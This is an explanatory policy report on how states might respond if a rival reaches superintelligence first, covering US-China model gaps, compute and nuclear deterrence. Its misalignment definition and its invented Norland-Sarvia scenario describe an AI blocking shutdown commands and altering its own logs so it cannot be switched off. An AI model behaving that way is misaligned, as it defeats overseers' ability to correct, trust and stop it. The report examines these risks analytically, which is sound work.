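# If a Rival State Reaches Superintelligence First: Strategic Responses, Secrecy and Openness

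## What does it mean for a rival state to reach superintelligence first?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In recent years officials, think tanks and AI companies, most of them American, have begun to ask what would happen if a hostile government built it before their own country or its allies did. Some expect that government would gain lasting dominance, while others doubt that superintelligence would lead so directly to power. Concern about who would build it first was part of the reason the Biden administration began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea.

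### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, such as a single system that could replace both a competent lawyer and a competent chemist. But definitions vary widely. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China, wrote in its *2024 Report to Congress* that AGI "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is close to what others call superintelligence. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A country could have AGI by Stokes's definition years before it had AGI by the Commission's. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*,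 a memo to the president from early 2025, treats AGI as a series of levels rather than a single threshold, and expects the next level to be reached that same year.

In its looser sense, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at almost everything, such as a system that could do a weapons laboratory's next ten years of research in a few months. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* uses a tighter definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it exceeds human ability in all strategically important domains, such as military planning, even if it writes dull novels.

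A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Mythos was one in the spring of 2026. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run such models. A laboratory with excellent researchers but too few chips will struggle to keep up, and CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) argues that American export controls have put Chinese developers in roughly that position.

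Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. The Chinese company Moonshot gives away the weights of its Kimi K3, while the leading American laboratories keep theirs private. A spy who copied a laboratory's private weights could run the model just as the laboratory does.

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers intended. Suppose engineers tell a system to keep a power grid running, and it learns to block their commands because a shutdown for repairs would count as failure. At worst, no one can control a misaligned system that is capable enough.

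### Three ways of being first

Reaching superintelligence first can mean being the first state to train a superintelligent system, the first to put one to military or economic use, or the first to use one while keeping control of it. Writers often conflate these meanings, but the difference affects nearly everything a rival might do in response.

Norland and Sarvia are two invented countries. In March a laboratory in Norland finishes training a superintelligent system and tells only its government. The engineers can't tell whether the system follows instructions or merely appears to, so they keep testing it on an isolated network. In June Sarvian spies copy the weights. Sarvia's generals are in more of a hurry, and by August the copy runs their cyber command and plans production in their drone factories. In November they find that the copy has been altering its own activity logs, and that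 they can't switch it off without losing their air defences. Norland deploys the original the following February, and its engineers can still stop and correct it.

Norland was the first to train the technology and the first to use it under control, but Sarvia was the first to use it at all. Any third government would have needed good intelligence in March, protection against Sarvian attack in August, and by November perhaps an emergency agreement with Sarvia against a system that neither of them controlled.

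There has already been a short gap between when companies trained powerful models and when the public could use them. In April 2026 America's leading AI companies built models with such strong hacking abilities that they chose not to release them to the public straight away, as a former White House official recounts in the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming*. Anyone judging progress by public releases would have dated it too late. A secretive government could make the gap much longer.

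People who focus on how states use AI think a short lead in training may matter little. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* argues that a three-month advantage in model quality can disappear quickly if the other side is better at integrating AI into its military operations. Jacob Helberg, a member of the US-China Commission, also referred to use when he spoke to Reuters about countries "first to exploit" rapid technological change, as quoted in a comment under the online forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*. Stokes argues more cautiously that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to worthwhile tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that this might sometimes not work.

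Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, disagrees in part. In his essay Situational Awareness, he suggests that possessing the first superintelligent systems might be enough to win, even before they are widely deployed, because they could disable an opponent's forces by hacking. If so, there would be almost no gap between training such systems and using them. The disagreement is largely about how fast ability turns into power, and nobody has yet observed the case that would settle it.

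Control of the AI gets the least attention in discussions of a race. Replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* why we should assume that the leading country would still control an AI strong enough to outweigh industry, alliances and every other source of national power. Sarvia's generals had no answer to this question, and being first to use the system was a disaster for them and their neighbours.

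### Whose rival?

Most of this literature is American, and "rival" in it means China. Anthropic calls a lead for the Chinese Communist Party "among the greatest threats to a successful transition" to powerful AI, arguing that automated surveillance and policing would free an authoritarian government from depending on human enforcers. Aschenbrenner writes that the survival of the free world is at stake.

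For Beijing, the rival that might get there first is the United States. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It came out a few days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai, and Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting complained that this line made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety limits. According to an essay on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at a Beijing university, no major power wants to fall behind. Chinese media regard the American bodies that warn about China as parties to the contest. The news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), calls the US-China Commission hawkish and quotes the analyst Denis Simon, who says Beijing sees it as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder.

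ChinaTechNews' *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026) reports that a House of Representatives committee asserted in November 2026 that the US and Chinese governments both treat leadership in AI as a national security priority. This is plausible, but it is less clear whether they are pursuing the same thing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who want to put AI to work across the economy (written testimony, Chan 2026). Transformer adds that China's main plan for spreading AI through industry never mentions AGI, and that the five-year plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring "development paths" towards it. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less momentous than the English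 term.

Some evidence does suggest that China is pursuing AGI. The Special Competitive Studies Project names two Beijing institutes that openly state AGI as an aim, and *China's Embodied AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes Chinese work on robots and drones as a separate route to AGI. Stokes considers four readings of Chinese policy and settles on a messy mixture in which AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence. It offers American planners limited reassurance, because priorities can change faster than a country can build defences. Chinese planners face less ambiguity about American aims, since American laboratories openly pursue AGI.

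### How the idea developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let one project dominate the world, and asked whether any project could gain one. He thought this depended on how fast AI improved. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish before the next one had begun that transition. If the transition took decades, several projects would be going through it at the same time. Such a project could be run by a company or a government, and Bostrom worried at least as much about whether its makers could control the superintelligence as about who they were.

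China became the central concern later. In 2017 its State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which alarmed American defence circles. That year, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". Transformer reports that one official came to regard this claim as a sales pitch. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* dates the real shift to 2021 and 2022, when a general worry about misuse of advanced AI narrowed to a worry that China would reach AGI first. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, some Biden officials came to think that AGI was near and would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep the advantage.

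Aschenbrenner gave this view its best-known statement in June 2024. He argued that billions of AI scientists and engineers might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the technological gap between the American-led coalition and Iraq in 1991. He thought China could still compete by building more power stations and data centres than the United States and by stealing algorithms or weights, which he considered easy given the laboratories' level of security. He also thought the size of the lead would affect safety, because a leader two years ahead could pause to check that its systems were under control, while one only two months ahead would almost certainly press on. Readers should know that he started a hedge fund shortly afterwards that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, though this does not refute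 his argument.

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's 2024 report, which all twelve members approved. The program would fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through long-term contracts, and the defence secretary would give their supplies the government's highest priority rating. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that he thought it critical for the United States to be the "first mover".

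The idea of racing to superintelligence quickly drew opposition. Katzke (2025) argued in January that the beliefs behind a race, above all that superintelligence would bring decisive military power, also imply that racing invites war and loss of control. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that states would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. By December 2025, according to CNAS (2025), proposals ranged from a Manhattan Project for AGI to military pre-emption to stop anyone from building it.

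In 2026 several writers questioned the idea of a race. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, disputed that there is a single finish line in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argued in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever is ahead. The Commission's emphasis also shifted. The first item in its 2025 report was a new agency for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. A March 2026 staff paper, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), warned that data from Chinese factories could give China an advantage, far more in using AI than in training it, that controls on training chips would not prevent.

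Yet the older language is still in use. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access, with the words "super intelligence" in the announcement's title. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) links to the announcement. Six months earlier the American and Chinese presidents had discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

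### Four phases

Stokes's report, which CNAS published in August 2026, divides the approach to AGI into four phases. The phases are a helpful guide because a response that makes sense in one may be useless or reckless in another. The table lists the main choices in each phase for a state that is behind or fears it soon will be.

| Phase | Main choices |
|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | Watch the rival's progress; restrict its access to chips and research; speed up at home; negotiate limits |
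| One state is on the cusp of AGI | Decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on; sabotage or attack; seek urgent talks |
| One state possesses AGI and the other does not | Copy or steal the technology; strengthen defences; bargain with the state that has it |
| Both states have AGI | Deter its use in war; agree on limits and check them; cooperate against loss of control |

Two of Stokes's recommendations show how much timing matters. He wants Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene, possibly with military strikes, to stop China if it is on the cusp of developing AGI. He also wants Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Diplomatic channels are worth having throughout. The same phases apply to Beijing, whose planners may have to decide what to do while an American laboratory is on the cusp.

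Stokes warns that the phases could blur together if AGI emerges gradually or out of sight, and a government that thinks of AGI in levels might never be able to identify a day on which its rival reached it. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) differ on whether this ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

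The scheme is also based on possession of the technology, so it leaves out whether the owner has used its system or can control it. In the invented case, Norland and Sarvia both possess the technology by June, two months before either uses it. The threshold is AGI, which Stokes defines modestly, well short of superintelligence. Two states could therefore both be in the last phase while one was only months from a far more powerful system. The other would then face the choices of the cusp again.

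## How close are rival states to the frontier, and how could one get ahead?

On most measures published in 2026, the best Chinese models are four to nine months behind the best American ones, and Chinese developers have far less compute. No other rival of the United States is close to either country. China could still reach superintelligence first, but as things stand it would probably need an American pause, a theft or a discovery of its own.

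### Measuring the gap

Testers often express the gap as a lag, the number of months between the release of a new Chinese model and that of the older American model that scores about the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines more than fifty benchmarks (standard sets of questions and tasks). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, some on unpublished problems. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released in June. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared models' hacking ability, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives each model a score instead of a lag, and Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a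 Chinese commentary, discusses its ranking of 8 December.

| Tester and date | Chinese models | Distance from the American frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | All leading models | Seven months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | About eight months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About six months overall, four in hacking |
| AISI, in Clark, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking only | Four to seven months |
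| Artificial Analysis, in Huxiu, December 2026 | MiniMax-M4 | 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 |

The gap between the best American and Chinese models widened in November, but not all of the change between January and December should be read as lost ground for China. The January gap of four points was measured before October, when Artificial Analysis changed its index to give more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model must carry out by itself. On the new index, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in about six weeks, because the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

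Chinese models fall further behind on harder tests. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of school competition mathematics, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. Developers may have trained their models on published questions, or the models may be worse at long pieces of work; either would explain the wider gap.

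Claims of near parity therefore need care. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Models whose scores differ by 3% can still be half a year apart, especially on tests that both have nearly mastered. The gap also changes with each release, so measuring it on the day of a big Chinese release gives a figure that flatters China. On Epoch's index, it fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and was back to 9 by November 2025, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

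Developers' own results also make their models look better than they are. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3 in July, and the model beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The two governments' testers then asked it to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in browser software. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. This preliminary test covered only one kind of skill, and the testers work for governments with a stake in the result, but it is still better evidence than benchmarks chosen by the company.

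None of these comparisons can show which models each side is keeping private, such as those that American laboratories held back in April. CAISI tests Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models by downloading their published weights, so it can't test a model that a Chinese company or the Chinese army keeps to itself. The American laboratories have more compute for building unreleased models, so public figures probably understate their lead. But this is a guess about secret projects, and governments shouldn't rely on it heavily.

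### What a lead in months is worth

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If Chinese models follow the same curve six months behind, American models can complete tasks 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, times as long. When an American model could finish a 24-hour task, a Chinese model could finish one of about seven and a half hours.

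With a four-month lead, a state's models could handle tasks 2.2 times as long as its rival's, and with a nine-month lead, 5.7 times as long. If task length doubled only every seven months, a six-month lead would mean tasks just 1.8 times as long. The difference in ability can therefore grow when progress speeds up, even if the lag stays at six months. However, a model that handles tasks three times as long needn't be three times as useful to an army.

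In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) argues that governments should identify dangerous abilities and check whether Chinese systems have them, rather than track how far those systems lag behind American ones. A Chinese system able to run a hacking campaign by itself, he argues, threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better. He also thinks that policy based on rankings encourages complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks.

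In June he wrote that Chinese models still needed human guidance for complex attacks but might manage without it sometime in 2026. The joint test published in July simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network with no active defenders, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable American models succeeded six or seven times out of ten. For a company with weak security, Kimi K3's rank matters less than the fact that anyone can download a model that sometimes succeeds.

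Remler is right about dangers that begin once a system is good enough, such as attacks on hospitals or power grids. His approach is less useful for judging who will reach superintelligence first, because that depends on who is ahead. A government needs to know the lag to estimate how much time it has, and it needs Remler's assessment of abilities to decide what it must already defend against.

### Compute, chips, electricity and talent

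In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China and a lead of six to nine months in models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the compute advantage at nine to one. Some of the difference may come from whether each estimate counts smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres.

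Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and finds that American policy could greatly change the ratio. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies, the American lead peaks in 2027 at seven times as much compute and falls to between three and five times as much by 2030. If Washington enforces strict controls, the United States has twelve times as much in 2027 and could have anywhere from five to seventeen times as much by 2030, depending mostly on how many chips China can make.

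The difference between individual laboratories can be much larger. Huxiu cites an estimate that by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, five times as much as ByteDance's main AI team and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. Beijing could reduce this disadvantage by pooling Chinese companies' chips in one national project. American compute would remain split between competing firms unless Washington did the same.

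Chinese chips are improving but don't yet match American chips in performance or volume. Feith testified in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States that year. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei's output, CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei's total computing power will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said China is "very, very close", but he had a commercial interest in selling chips there. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Blablová and Rahman, finds that Chinese hardware is catching up on several measures, but that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia.

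China has several times the generating capacity of the United States, according to Adamson, Khan and colleagues in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*. This helps China run less efficient chips in large numbers, but the extra electricity is of little use without enough chips. If Huawei solved its production problems, electricity could become the main constraint, and the United States would be short of it.

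China and the United States are closer in talent. Adamson and colleagues note that China produces more doctoral graduates in science and engineering, and Caixin Global reports that it accounts for 41% of top AI papers. But Stanford counted 50 notable models from American organisations and 30 from China. Wang attributes this gap to the many Chinese researchers who move to the United States for higher salaries, strong colleagues and more compute. The chip shortage may therefore be driving some of China's best researchers abroad.

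### Is China trying to build AGI?

China's leaders give AI a very high priority without making AGI their stated goal. The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in 2026, puts AI first among its "frontier technologies", ahead of quantum computing and fusion energy, according to Remler. The plan also prioritises AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through government and the economy. Xi Jinping has called technology "the main arena of international competition", which is a reason to want the best AI but not necessarily AGI. That fits CNAS's finding that AGI is not, so far, the "North Star" of China's AI community.

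Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than the plan does. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, presents it as a pure research laboratory dedicated to AGI, and Remler says Moonshot and Zhipu have a similar vision. He thinks Americans exaggerate when they describe Chinese developers as interested only in practical applications. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese interest in progress other than AGI partly to constraints on the industry and partly to Beijing's policy. If the supply of chips is one of those constraints, improving it might make Chinese companies more like American ones.

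Chinese writers also disagree about how well their country is doing. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in early 2026 that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". China Daily reported in October that it was narrowing. The Huxiu commentary acknowledges that Chinese models have fallen out of the top ten, but calls this a change of gear in a long race. It predicts that losing American chips and model outputs will push Chinese laboratories to develop their own methods.

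A government could end up with AGI without pursuing it today. A private company such as DeepSeek or Moonshot could get close, and the state could then take over. Remler points out that Chinese law obliges every organisation to support intelligence work, and that no company is politically able to refuse the party. Beijing's present aims are therefore a better guide to how much money and compute it will commit now than to what it would do with a breakthrough.

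### How a trailing state could arrive first

The time a follower needs to catch up with the leader is the lead divided by the difference in their speeds. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries are now progressing at the same pace. If American progress stopped and China kept its present pace, it would catch up in six months. If the Americans slowed to half speed, or if China sped up to one and a half times its present pace while the Americans kept theirs, it would take a year.

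**An algorithmic breakthrough** could let China do more with its chips. Chan describes several Chinese advances, including a DeepSeek technique that reduces the computing and memory a model needs, and a Moonshot design that handles very long texts at much lower cost. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three leading frontier labs while China has dozens of strong ones. That gives China many chances to make a discovery. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, yet MiniMax now has China's highest-ranked model.

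It is hard to tell how much of China's progress comes from such advances. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of it to capabilities extracted from American models. In September, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cited analysts who said efficiency was also part of the explanation. SCSP concedes that benchmark results can't separate the two. The distinction matters because distillation, training on another model's outputs, helps a laboratory copy a leader but not pass it.

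Recent prices also cast doubt on a Chinese edge in efficiency. In May, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 more cost-efficient than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. But by December, according to Huxiu, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost five times as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and scored 15 points lower. Prices are only a rough guide to efficiency, since companies can sell at a loss, but they give little sign of a secret Chinese method.

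By a crude calculation, a country with a ninth of the leader's compute would need methods nine times as efficient just to catch up. Competitors can also copy published methods. Zhipu has adopted DeepSeek's technique, and American laboratories can read the same papers and apply the ideas on far more chips. To stay ahead for long, China would probably have to keep its breakthrough secret.

**Theft of weights** could close the gap in a day. It would not create a lead by itself, because the owner would still have the model, its researchers and more chips. With a ninth of the compute, China could run about a ninth as many copies. But the thief could be first to use the system if the owner was holding it back for testing, as Sarvia was in the invented case. The thief's lead could grow if the owner didn't notice the theft and kept testing for months.

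**A slowdown by the leader** has been debated since Anthropic and others began calling for limits on how fast frontier AI is developed. As Rhodium Group describes their argument, the United States can safely slow down only if controls slow China too. Parrack is less worried, because he thinks the main American advantage is compute rather than a research lead of a few months. More compute allows for more AI researchers, more experiments and more AI workers in the economy, and the United States would keep its chips during a pause in development.

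Parrack considers three ways this could go wrong. China might pool its compute when the United States couldn't, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. The last worries me less because the leader has spare capacity, but regaining the lead would depend on noticing in time that China has caught up and restarting quickly. A slowdown might also be unintended. Rhodium Group describes a growing American backlash against data centres, and if the United States stopped building them, it would give up the advantage Parrack's argument depends on.

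**Faster automation of research** could change how quickly each country advances. AI already helps to build new AI, and Rhodium Group thinks models that can build their successors without people may be near. The effect on the race depends mainly on whether such models would give the first country to build them a sudden, decisive lead or gradual gains that others could match. A country six months behind could win by making a sudden jump first, while gradual gains would probably most benefit the country with more compute.

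So far the published evidence favours the American laboratories. Huxiu reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's model research tasks in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. At OpenAI, the work AI agents did each day per researcher rose from half a working day in May to 5.7 working days in October. But the number of experiments per active researcher was only 1.68 times its 2025 level, so more AI labour has not produced an equal increase in experiments, let alone in discoveries.

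China could try to move faster by letting AI systems run research with less human checking, but this would make it easier to miss a misaligned system. Pooling chips seems more reliable, though it would take them away from the companies now using them to serve customers. The most plausible way for China to reach superintelligence first probably combines several of these routes. For example, it could steal a strong research model during an American pause and run it on a national pool of chips.

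### Russia and other states

Every frontier model since 2023 on Epoch AI's index has come from the United States, and China is the only rival state whose models are regularly within a year of the frontier. Remler's report describes Russia, Iran and North Korea mainly as beneficiaries of Chinese models that their hackers can download. Those models could make the three states more dangerous without bringing them any closer to building superintelligence. Theft is the only way a state like Russia might get near the frontier, and even then it would need enough chips to run the stolen model and far more to improve it.

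## What would a state gain by being first?

The first state with superintelligence would probably gain wealth and military strength, perhaps a great deal of both. Its ability to dominate other nuclear powers is much less certain. The state could also lose control of its system and gain nothing.

### The argument for a decisive advantage

The case for lasting dominance has four premises:

1. Superintelligence makes scientific and military research much faster.
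2. The research soon yields far better weapons and far greater wealth.
3. Rivals can't catch up before the leader uses its advantage.
4. Rivals' nuclear weapons no longer protect them.

All four conditions must hold for a state to gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power. The leading state could overpower a country without nuclear weapons even if nuclear deterrence still worked elsewhere.

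In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects that a lead of a couple of years would let a state destroy a rival's military power, including its nuclear forces, without heavy casualties of its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more guarded in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", where a state can subdue its adversaries but must still fear their nuclear weapons, from "strategic monopoly", where it no longer has to fear them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the further possibility that, beyond some point, the leader might be able to keep or extend its lead indefinitely.

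### From faster research to better weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each doing world-class research about 100 times as fast as a person, which on paper equals the labour of a million researchers. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, they note, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

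*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers what faster research could mean for submarines. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States is building would not yet have made its first deployment, but the science of detecting submarines would already be fifty years ahead of where its planners expected it to be when that submarine retired.

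There is still little evidence for a speed-up on that scale. In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of AI's effect on science, though they thought the case was getting stronger. They also quote sceptics who warn that AI could keep bad theories in use longer by improving their predictions. AI has since made striking discoveries in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but somebody still has to build a new submarine sensor and test it at sea.

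Turning discoveries into weapons takes still more time. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that a military unable to absorb AI is like someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Aschenbrenner argues that robots would do the building as well. He thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year, with robot factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The time needed to turn discoveries into weapons therefore depends a lot on how quickly robots could build more robots.

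Hacking is the main exception, because cyberweapons don't have to be built in factories. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. The model's owner could put it to work almost immediately.

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the 1991 Gulf War supports the premise that better weapons win conventional wars. The American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. It lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison can't show whether a similar lead would be decisive against a nuclear power such as China or the United States.

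### Could rivals catch up in time?

Delaney points out that no single threshold would make a state supreme. If the United States built superintelligence a week before China did, the week would probably matter little. The gap in ability is what matters, and it depends on both the length of the lead and the speed of progress. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, so the AI of a state with a six-month lead could handle tasks about three times as long as its rival's could. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would amount to six doublings, or tasks 64 times as long.

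A similar effect could appear in the economy. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one a year behind the other. If both grow at a steady 20% a year, the leader stays 1.2 times as rich as the follower. But if growth speeds up until the leader's economy doubles in a year, the leader becomes twice as rich as the follower. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* calls a version of this the Superexponential Growth Argument. A state could become dominant this way without fighting anyone, though Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

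RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* tested such claims in simulations across a wide range of assumptions. In some runs, the early lead shrank because technology spread to the follower or the leader couldn't invest fast enough. In others, feedback passed a critical level and even a modest lead kept growing. This could happen without AI improving itself, if the leader learned from the data its systems gathered in use or spent its profits on more data centres.

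Theft would help a follower keep up, but a stolen model is less useful to a state with few chips. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are close to the frontier because of their talent, loopholes in export controls, and distillation. Americans could try to close the loopholes and block distillation, but China would keep its talent. The premise that rivals can't catch up is therefore plausible if progress becomes very fast and the leader guards its work well. If progress stays near its present pace, a six-month lead looks too short to transform an army, let alone the nuclear balance.

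### Fearon's defence of nuclear deterrence

The political scientist James Fearon gives the fullest reply to the decisive-advantage argument in Perry World House's 2025 collection. He doesn't deny that AI could become enormously capable, but he argues that nuclear weapons would stop even a state with superintelligence from conquering or freely coercing another nuclear state.

Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, a state like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today its nuclear forces make invasion far too dangerous. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have given it no noticeable ability to make the Kim regime give up its weapons programme.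 Fearon argues that a state with a huge economy built on AI would face the same obstacle.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the winner. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its conventional strength. Kim Jong Un, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him. Fearon thinks war is still possible and that the risk rises with the stakes, as it did over Berlin and Cuba and could over Taiwan.

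This picture depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. AI could cancel that ability only by enabling a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence.

**A disarming strike** would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time. This would take thousands of steps, many of them dependent on hardware that might fail, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack under real conditions. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds of success. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets would destroy them all only 37% of the time. With a 99.9% chance for each, it would still miss at least one about one time in ten. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the careers charity 80,000 Hours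 that a single missile submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

An attacker could search for a defender's weapons using sensor fusion, which combines noisy readings from many instruments into one reliable picture. Edward Geist, whose 2023 book Fearon draws on, argues that finding every weapon this way is computationally intractable, however good the computer, and that the defender can use decoys to make it harder still. Some intractable problems have good approximate solutions, but an approximation is less useful to an attacker who must find every submarine.

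Fearon adds that states can randomise their plans. If a general chooses a plan by tossing a coin in a private room, no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out. To guard against hacking, states can disconnect nuclear command systems from outside networks and distribute random codes on paper. He notes that if the oceans became transparent, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the forces that hunt them.

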